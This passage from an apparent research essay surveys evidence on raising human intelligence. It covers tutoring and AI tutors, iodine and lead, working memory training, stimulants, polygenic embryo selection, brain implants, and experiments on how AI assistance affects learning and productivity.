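Schools can also try to teach better in the same number of years, for example by giving pupils a tutor. In 1984 the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that the average tutored pupil scored two standard deviations above the average pupil in an ordinary class, which is higher than about 98% of that class. Technologists including Mark Zuckerberg and Sal Khan have cited this figure to show what personal teaching could do.

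The evidence came from small experiments by Bloom's doctoral students in Chicago. The lessons lasted about three weeks and covered topics that were new to the pupils, who were then tested on those topics. Tutored pupils also took regular quizzes and had to correct their mistakes before moving on, so the experiments did not measure the effect of tutoring alone. Later reviews found much smaller effects. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review put the benefit of human tutoring at 0.79 standard deviations and that of software that guided pupils step by step at 0.76. Loeb and Robinson's *Tutoring* reports averages of 0.29 to 0.37 from more recent meta-analyses of randomised trials.

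*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42. It then looked at the larger American programmes that used independent standardised tests.

| Evidence | Effect size | Where the gain would place an average pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's claim | 2.0 | 98th percentile |
| All 265 trials | 0.42 | 66th |
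| US programmes with 400 to 999 pupils | 0.21 | 58th |
| US programmes with 1,000 pupils or more | 0.16 | 56th |

Kraft and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Bigger programmes give each tutor more pupils and hold fewer sessions, and the quality of delivery often slips. These programmes may also reach pupils who need less help. Part of the decline may be artificial, because small trials often choose pupils with similar scores, which inflates the effect size. Evidence is mixed on whether selective publication exaggerated the results of small trials.

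Tutoring also helps younger children more. AIBM, a US research institute, reports effects of 0.41 for the youngest children and 0.13 for grades 6 to 11, mainly because literacy tutoring helps older pupils less. Nearly three-quarters of the estimates that Kraft and colleagues used came from elementary school literacy programmes, so their overall average is weak evidence of how much maths tutoring helps teenagers.

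An effect of 0.16 standard deviations is still worthwhile, given that the median US pupil fell behind by 0.24 in maths and 0.13 in reading during the pandemic. But large programmes don't reliably achieve even that. The Hechinger Report describes a big post-pandemic programme that failed to raise course grades. Its only positive result was a tiny fraction of what earlier studies had found. Kraft told the outlet that researchers needed to adjust their expectations.

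### Trials of AI tutors

AI tutors could remove the shortage of human ones, and the first randomised trials are encouraging. In a Harvard physics course with 194 students, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had half the class study one topic at home with an AI tutor while the other half had an interactive lesson, then swapped the groups for the next topic. Students scored 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations higher after the AI lessons and typically spent less time on them. However, the experiment covered only two lessons, and students took each test immediately afterwards. The researchers had also carefully written the tutor's instructions and given it worked solutions.

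De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial for the World Bank in Nigeria, where secondary pupils used a chatbot in teacher-supervised English sessions after school for six weeks. These pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The control group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain could have come from additional teaching time.

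A third trial, by Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi in 2025, compared AI with human tutors. In it, 165 pupils at British secondary schools got help by text chat when they made a mistake in maths. Human tutors checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them. Pupils helped by the supervised AI then solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for those helped by humans alone. The sample is too small to establish that the AI was better, but it was not obviously worse.

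None of these trials tested whether the gains lasted a year, and the largest effect came from the shortest trial. Bloom's result had the same weaknesses, so it would be unwise to expect a national programme to match the Harvard effect. AI tutors should avoid one cause of the smaller effects in large programmes, since the thousandth pupil gets the same tutor as the first. But pupils may stop using them, or copy the answers instead of thinking for themselves.

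### The rise in test scores, and its reversal

Average IQ scores rose during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three points a decade. That adds up to 30 points over a century, so someone with an average score in 1920 would score about 70 by the norms of 2020. Clinicians treat a score that low as a possible sign of intellectual disability. Most people in 1920 had no such disability, so the rise can't mean that people became more intelligent in every sense.

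Researchers have proposed many causes for the rise in intelligence test scores, including longer education, smaller families, new technology, familiarity with tests, better nutrition and less lead in the blood. Schooling is a plausible cause because it became much more common over the same period and raises the same kind of scores. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the pattern across tests also fits. A meta-analysis found that the abilities that improved most tend to depend less on *g*, and their own study linked schooling to specific skills rather than to *g*.

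The trend has since reversed in some countries. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Danish scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s, then stagnated, and declined from the early 2000s. Finnish scores fell after 1997, and Norwegian conscripts' results in arithmetic and vocabulary dropped sharply from the mid-1990s.

One proposed explanation for falling scores is that less able parents have more children and pass on genes for lower scores. Norwegian records allow a good test of this because they can be used to compare brothers, who have the same parents. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose until those born around 1975 and then fell, and the same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers. Neither immigration nor a change in which families have the most children can explain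 a difference between brothers. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* also cites a Swedish study of men born from 1951 to 1967 in which those with higher scores had more children, which contradicts the premise that less able parents have more.

That leaves changes in people's surroundings or in what the tests measure. Norwegian conscripts may do worse at arithmetic because they use calculators, and at vocabulary because the test uses dated words. But *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* also reports a decline on a wordless test of reasoning with visual figures, among about 19,500 German pupils tested in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The study's statistical checks suggest that the test measured the same ability each time. The last round followed the pandemic's school closures, which may account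 for some of the fall.

### What limits teaching

Each added year of full-time education takes up about 2% of the working time in a 45-year career, so countries where most people already study until 18 or later have less to gain from adding more.

Better teaching takes up teachers' time. US schools define intensive tutoring as at least three half-hour sessions a week. Over 30 weeks that is 45 hours for each pupil, or 1,125 hours for a class of 25 if the tutoring is one-to-one. Most teachers teach fewer hours than that in a year, so tutoring every pupil individually would require more than twice as many teachers. Groups of three would cut the hours to 375, but each pupil would probably make less progress. In December 2022, 37% of US schools said they offered intensive tutoring, but only a fifth of those strongly agreed that they could provide it to every pupil who needed it.

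Schools also have to teach each new child from the beginning. A country can pass on its textbooks and teaching methods and improve them over generations, but a child whose parents both have doctorates still starts by learning the alphabet.

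## Changing the brain: health, drugs, genetic selection and implants

Poor nutrition and poisoning can lower a child's ability before school begins. Preventing that harm is the best-established way to raise ability by acting on the brain itself. The evidence is less encouraging for training and drugs meant to improve healthy brains, and most of the gains people predict from genetic selection, gene editing and implants have not yet happened.

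### Iodine

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which control how nerve cells in a developing brain move into place, mature and grow the fatty sheath that speeds up their signals. Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2013), in *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*, explain that many organs can compensate for a mild shortage, but hormone levels in the brain still fall.

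A review of 24 studies first reported that iodine-deficient children scored 6.9 to 10.2 IQ points lower than others. The upper figure was too high because the reviewers had used a standard error as a standard deviation in one trial, which made the effect look almost twice as large as it was. The *Correction* (2014) lowered the range to 6.9 to 8.1 points, with a best estimate of 7.5.

Only two of the studies were randomised trials, each with fewer than 50 children per group. In Peru, children whose mothers had received iodine scored 80 on average and the others 75, a difference that chance could explain. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, the averages were 115 and 103. Most of the other studies compared groups that may have differed in more than iodine. An earlier meta-analysis found that communities with enough iodine scored 10 points higher than those without, but that scores rose by only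 8 points when researchers supplied it.

The effect of iodine depends heavily on when it is given. In a study in Ecuador, children whose mothers received iodine before conception scored about 84, compared with 73 for untreated children. When treatment began between the fourth and seventh months of pregnancy, the averages were 72 and 69, which is not a reliable difference. Among schoolchildren, trials in Indonesia and Bolivia found no benefit, and trials in New Zealand and Albania found a benefit on only half of the tests.

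*Iodine Intake and Related Cognitive Function Impairments in Elementary Schoolchildren* cites a 2011 estimate that 241 million school-age children were still at risk of iodine deficiency disorders.

### Lead

Lead does the most harm to young children, who absorb four to five times as much of it from their surroundings as adults do and whose brains are less protected from substances in the blood. Treatment can't reverse the damage. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study that followed children to the age of five. Their IQ fell by an estimated 7.4 points as lead in the blood rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30. The average loss per microgram was therefore about six times as large in the lower range.

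For decades the main source of lead was leaded petrol. McFarland and colleagues, cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, estimate that it lowered the IQ of the living US population by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. Shanghai began to phase it out in 1997. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% that year to 5.8% by 2006, and estimates that average IQ rose by three points as a result. That may be too high, because the average level fell by only two micrograms, which would be worth about 1.5 points at the rate in the children's study.

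These gains are large for a public health measure, and they reach whole populations without taking up teachers' time. But they are limited, because a child who already has enough iodine gains nothing from more, and lead levels can't fall below zero. In the United States, 97.5% of young children had less than 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood when the authorities set their current reference level in 2021. At 0.74 points per microgram, removing all of that lead would give most children less than 2.6 points, or somewhat more if the first traces do the most harm. Better nutrition and less lead may explain part of the twentieth-century rise in test scores, but a country can make that gain only once.

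### Training working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it, as in mental arithmetic. People with more of it tend to do better on reasoning tests, so psychologists hoped that exercising it would raise intelligence. In a typical exercise, called n-back, letters appear one at a time, and the player presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one shown, say, three letters earlier.

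Melby-Lervåg and colleagues pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises their results for comparisons in which the control group also did an activity. Training improved performance on the practised tasks by about 0.8 standard deviations and on other working memory tests by 0.3. The average effect on reasoning, vocabulary, reading and arithmetic was below 0.1, equivalent to less than 1.5 points on an IQ scale.

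Even the small gain in adults' non-verbal reasoning is doubtful. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* notes that the five largest results came from groups of fewer than 20 people who took only one reasoning test. In four of the five, the control group's scores fell, for no known reason, by more than the trained group's scores rose. If trained people gain two points and the control group loses three, the calculated effect of training is five points.

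Results in children are similar. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory*, studied 69 children aged eight to ten. The 42 who did ten training sessions improved in working memory but not in intelligence.

Training programmes in this research commonly lasted ten or twelve hours, compared with many hundreds of hours in a school year. That was long enough to produce large gains on the practised tasks, but almost none of the improvement carried over to other tasks. A much longer programme might do more, but anyone selling one would need evidence of far transfer, which these trials did not find.

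### Stimulants and modafinil

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) raises levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, which carry signals between nerve cells. Doctors prescribe it for attention disorders, and some healthy students take it to study. A meta-analysis cited in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* found some benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or in planning and self-control. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an effect of methylphenidate as large as 1.4 standard deviations, yet concludes that drugs work no better overall than sleep, exercise and computer training.

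*Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* reports an experiment in which the drug did not improve performance at any of several doses, but people who took it felt better, which could help explain its reputation. The experiment was a poor test of attention, however, because many participants scored close to full marks and had little room to improve.

Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, keeps people awake. A few studies show improvements in thinking, and *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”* reports a larger benefit in people who are short of sleep. The average effect in rested adults is small. Much of the drug's value therefore comes from restoring a tired person's normal ability, and the effect lasts only until the drug wears off.

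In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a general reason to expect little from simple changes of this kind. If evolution could easily have raised intelligence through a change with no drawback, it probably would have done so already, so any remaining change is likely to have one. This rule is known as Algernon's law. It has exceptions. Evolution could not add iodine to soil that lacked it, and a brain that used more energy would have been a serious burden during a famine but is hardly one today.

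### Embryo selection

Thousands of genetic variants contribute to differences in IQ between people, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score adds up the variants in one person's DNA, weighting each by how strongly large studies have linked it with IQ. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, so a clinic can compute a score for each and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest.

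The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain ≈ 15 × √(R²/2) × m

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves R² because the genetic variation among siblings is only about half that of the whole population. The last term, m, is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, where n is the number of embryos. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

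Suppose a couple has ten embryos and a genetic score predicts 5% of the variation in IQ. Siblings vary about half as much as the population, measured by variance, so the calculation uses 0.025, whose square root is 0.158. Multiplying by 15, the standard deviation of IQ, and by 1.54, the average number of standard deviations by which the best of ten draws exceeds the mean, gives a gain of about 3.65 IQ points. A score that predicted four times as much of the variation would double the gain. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten would also only about double it, because the expected best draw rises slowly as the number of draws increases.

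In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested this reasoning with real DNA. They combined the genomes of young Greek men in random pairs to simulate embryos, then applied a genetic score that predicted 4.3% of the variation in IQ. The highest-scoring of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

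Older couples would gain less. About 60% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 40, so ten embryos might leave four to choose from. The gain in the earlier example would then fall from 3.65 points to 2.4, and the chosen embryo might still not lead to a birth. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the group of one of the study's senior researchers, gives further reasons to expect a smaller gain. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because some variants mark a family's ancestry or home environment, which siblings share. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry.

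Even if genetic selection raises the average, a particular family may gain little or nothing. Karavani and colleagues studied height, which genetic scores predict much better than IQ, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest genetic score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five. In their optimistic case for IQ, selection raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106, but the child still has about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

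### Why the estimates differ

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014) gave a much higher figure. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), their simulation gave 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos because they treated the embryos' genetic potential as fully known, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings. In the formula, that corresponds to a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ. They still expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

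Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used studies of unrelated people to put the ceiling at 9 points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that the ceiling should be based on comparisons between siblings, which lower it to 6 points.

Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, has since reported a better score. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports that the score predicted 16.4% of the variation in reasoning among UK Biobank volunteers. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, those whose scores differed by one standard deviation differed in reasoning by an average of 0.355 standard deviations, compared with 0.406 among unrelated people. Squaring 0.355 gives an effective R² of 12.6%, so the expected gain is about 5.8 IQ points when choosing among ten embryos and 4.4 when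 choosing among five.

| Estimate | Share of IQ variation predicted | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 points |
| Calculated from Herasight's sibling result | 12.6% | 5.8 points |
| The Infinitesimal, ceiling | 14% | 6 points |
| Gwern, ceiling | 33% | 9 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points |

The company's polygenic score comes close to what a leading critic had treated as the maximum. Whether that maximum holds depends partly on the quality of the tests. A short test measures reasoning with a lot of error, which makes any polygenic score look less accurate. Herasight's researchers correct for this in an April 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026).

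The journal's *Editor's Note* on the April paper says that nobody can independently verify the score's accuracy without details of the algorithm, which the company has not released, although researchers can check other findings.

### Objections to choosing embryos for IQ

Many genetic variants affect several traits, so selecting for IQ may also select for unwanted traits. Variants linked to higher IQ tend to be associated with a higher risk of autism and anorexia and with lower conscientiousness, but also with a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. The Infinitesimal calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment, a related trait, could raise the risk of bipolar disorder about 1.4-fold. The same essay says the danger may be smaller, because some of these links weaken when researchers compare siblings.

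Parents could also screen for the unwanted conditions, but they would then select less strongly for IQ. If they give equal weight to IQ and one unrelated trait, the gain in each falls to about 71% of what selecting for it alone would give, so a gain of 5.8 IQ points becomes 4.1. Companies already sell health scores of this kind. When Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* applied Herasight's longevity index to 20 embryos, the top one gained 1.66 years of healthy life.

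The ethical objections start from the history of eugenics, in which governments forcibly sterilised people they judged mentally unfit. Supporters reply that parents who choose among their own embryos aren't coercing anyone, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents ought to select the child with the best prospects. Karavani and colleagues answer that problems of fairness remain even without coercion, because IVF is expensive. Rich families can buy tutoring too, but children can pass on part of a genetic advantage to their own children.

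A more practical complaint is that customers can't tell what they are buying. Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a clinic may use it, and that companies face few consequences for misleading advertisements. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening is not ready for fertility clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. When Karavani and colleagues reviewed national rules in 2019, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only where the risk of a serious disease was high, China and Israel did not permit selection for traits, and the United States left the matter unregulated.

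### Editing genes, and the wait for results

Selection can only pick the best combination of genetic variants that two parents produce. Gene editing could in principle change the variants themselves. Doctors already use it on single genes. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease that US regulators approved in 2023, edits a patient's blood stem cells outside the body. Raising IQ would be much harder, because each variant has such a small effect. A commenter in the online discussion *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* estimates that creating an exceptional mind would take a few hundred edits to one early cell, assuming researchers knew which variants cause higher intelligence rather than merely accompany it.

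Every edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away" (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*). Editing an adult's brain looks even harder, because the tools would have to reach billions of cells and many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood.

In iterated embryo selection, which needs no editing, laboratory workers would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and repeat. Each generation might take six months instead of decades. Nobody can yet do this with human cells. The main obstacle, according to tsvibt, is giving laboratory-made cells the right chemical marks on their DNA, which determine which genes are active. Sperm and eggs acquire these marks naturally, and a laboratory-made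 cell needs them to develop into a healthy baby.

None of these methods could help research soon. A child from an embryo chosen today would finish a first degree around 2048. The eventual effect on research could be larger than a gain of a few IQ points might seem to imply, because a small rise in a group's average can greatly increase the proportion with very high scores. If the average rose by 5.8 points and the spread stayed the same, the share scoring above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 220. But the group would include only children whose parents used IVF and chose embryos for IQ.

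### Brain implants

Brain–computer interfaces involve no such delay, because surgeons can implant them in adults. The implants use electrodes to record from nerve cells or stimulate them. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, have restored some hearing to many deaf people. Newer devices record activity from the parts of the brain that control movement and let paralysed people move a cursor or produce words.

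In 2023, Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech could produce 62 words a minute through a brain implant by attempting to speak, with about one word in four wrong. An implant system at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024, was about 97% accurate at 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so these devices greatly help people who can't speak but would be slower than speech for a healthy person.

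A faster connection might not improve thinking either. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits, or yes-or-no choices, a second. A fast typist presses ten keys a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit, because readers can largely guess the next letter from those before it. By the same measure, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second, and conversation about 13. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second. If people decide what to say about as fast as they can already say it, most of the capacity of a faster connection out of the brain would go unused, and a faster connection into the brain would add to information that it already mostly discards.

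However, the estimate counts what people do, not the calculations inside their heads, so it doesn't rule out a gain from connecting parts of the brain more closely. Benson-Tilsen considers such connections more promising than a link to a computer, because nerve cells can learn to work together, whereas programmers don't know what signals would help them think. Current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect would need more than a million. The bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain has about 200 million. Present electrodes also kill more nerve cells than they record from.

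### The case for much stronger augmentation

Benson-Tilsen argues that people alive today can't work out how to build highly advanced AI safely in the time available, so society should delay such AI and first create people who can. The goal is to create many people with an IQ of 205, seven standard deviations above average, which would require far larger gains than any existing method can give. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only about 120 billion people have ever lived.

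The proposed route is to produce a cell whose polygenic score is ten standard deviations above average and grow a child from it. If the score predicts a little over a ninth of the variation in IQ, its correlation with IQ is about one third, so a ten standard deviation increase in the score would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Raising IQ by seven standard deviations would require a correlation of 0.7, which means the score would have to predict about half of all variation. Both figures also assume that the effects of variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has. Researchers measured these effects in ordinary people, and no data can yet show whether they hold so far outside the normal range.

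The main dispute is whether there is enough time. In the comments on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a critic who researched augmentation for several years before turning to AI safety says that AI will not leave time for even one new generation. If Mowshowitz is right that AI may be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, children conceived now would grow up decades too late. Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably time, and that delaying AI is useful only if someone uses the delay to find a way out. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for projects in the field, concedes that genetic methods can help only future children and are harder to improve by trial and error than engineering.

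Other commenters doubt that the result would be safe or fair. Some point out that greater intelligence might change people's values, just as it might change an AI's, and that only a small part of the world would have access to the technology. Another suggests starting with modest gains, since people two standard deviations smarter could develop the next method themselves. The reply is that each round would still take about ten years, because newly enhanced adults would have to learn the relevant science.

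In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Benson-Tilsen sets out why augmentation should reduce the risk from AI and asks for counterarguments. The two technologies might not compete at all. AI systems that can do biological research might solve gene editing or electrode design faster than people could, in which case slowing AI would also slow augmentation. This would not reassure anyone who thinks augmented people must come first.

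## Tools that extend human thinking

Tools can raise what adults achieve today, without surgery or waiting for the next generation. The best-known statement of this idea is Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, argued for improving a person and the tools and methods that person has learned to use as a single system.

### Engelbart's pencil and brick

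Someone who multiplies 482 by 37 on paper uses artefacts (pencil and paper), a language (written digits), a method (long multiplication) and training (years of school practice). The pencil is useless for this calculation without both the digits and the method, so Engelbart treated the person and all four aids as one system.

To show how much tools matter, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower, less precise and more tiring. If the brick cut a writer's speed from 20 words a minute to five, a 3,000-word argument would take ten hours instead of two and a half, and fewer people would bother to write one. Engelbart thought that if people had only ever had such pencils, businesses and governments would have kept records so differently that society would have taken a different form, even with brains as good as ours.

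Better tools extend human thinking, but people have to change their methods to get the full benefit. Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from earlier drafts. At first it would only save retyping. Later, a writer might put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them, which would make longer chains of reasoning manageable. A trial in the first week would therefore measure little of the gain.

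### Is a notebook part of the mind?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, went further and argued that some tools are part of the mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook. To visit a museum, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while a woman called Inga remembers it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Not every tool qualifies, but Otto always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what is in it. In the philosopher Brie Gertler's summary of the argument, a calculator that someone always carries and regularly uses may qualify too.

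The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can be closely connected to thinking without being part of it, just as a pencil helps a mathematician calculate but doesn't think. Supporters reply that Otto and the notebook do the remembering together. Still, a notebook differs from memory in important ways. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she may immediately drop her plan to have lunch next door, but a new entry on page 40 of Otto's notebook doesn't change page 12.

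An experimenter has to decide whether to test people with their tools or without them. A pupil with a calculator can multiply six-digit numbers in seconds, but without it may be slower than one who practised by hand. An engineering firm whose staff have all forgotten long division can design better bridges than its predecessors did with slide rules. Performance with a tool, performance after losing it and the achievements of a group that uses it are three different quantities. Arguments about whether AI makes people cleverer often use evidence about one to support a claim about another.

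### What people can do once the AI is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practising maths. One group used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. On a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Students who had used the tutor version only matched the control group, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

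PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most users of the ordinary chatbot simply asked for the answer, and that the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. The students may have done worse because they copied mistakes or because they thought less.

A newer experiment largely rules out copied mistakes as the whole explanation, because it gave the AI, GPT-5, the correct solution to every problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 585 adults who first solved three easy fraction problems alone. About half then had the AI for the next 11 problems, and afterwards everyone did three more without help. The AI group got 71% of these right and the control group 77%.

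An earlier version of the experiment had shown a much larger gap, 57% against 74%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could pass that check by copying. The later version selected people on problems they had solved alone.

In the later version, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they scored 65% on the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations scored 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to ask for answers. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some participants may have done worse because they lost patience, not because their skills had declined. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show the effects of years of use.

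In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning on the job by asking 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older model. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 50% and the control group about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that chance could explain.

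Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
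| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who handed it the whole task, and they learned about as much as the control group. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, though the groups were very small and better programmers may have asked better questions.

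In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Belem and colleagues tried to vary AI use directly by charging for it. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. In the middle of the session, some could pay points worth a few cents to learn from the AI where one object belonged. People offered the lower price asked for help about twice as often as those offered the higher one. Between the first and last rounds, both without AI, the lower-price group's speed at placing objects correctly improved about a third less than the speed of people who never had the option. The evidence for this difference is weak, and accuracy in the last round was the same in all groups. Independent effort predicted improvement better than the number of requests for help did.

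These experiments are reasonably consistent. People learn less when the AI does the work they would have learned from, so designers of AI tutors build them to withhold answers. No one knows how large the loss is over months or years.

### Does AI save skilled people time?

Programmers who already know the job may care more about speed than about learning. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%.

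That result is now largely out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

The second trial probably understates the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. Suppose ten tasks would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the programmers keep three of those four out of the trial, the measured saving on the remaining seven tasks is only 7%.

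METR believes AI was speeding up programmers more by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. The mistaken estimates of 2025 are also a reason to distrust self-reports, including those from staff at AI laboratories.

### Is the pair better than its stronger member?

People usually do better with an AI than alone. A company choosing how to get a job done also has to ask whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone.

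*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

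Two tasks from one of these experiments show how this can happen. People identified birds correctly in 81% of pictures and the AI in 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

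*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that these experiments predate the leading language models and mostly tested systems that only sort things into categories. The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its advice and people got this feedback, human–AI pairs outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, the pairs did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The 0.3 figure is uncertain, and no experiment varied only the feedback.

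Results with newer models are mixed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made the final stock decisions after seeing a language model's advice did about 10% better than people alone or the model alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament for predicting the success of new ventures, the best human's predictions combined with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro were no better than the model's alone. The human and the model never discussed their predictions, though, so working together might have produced better ones.

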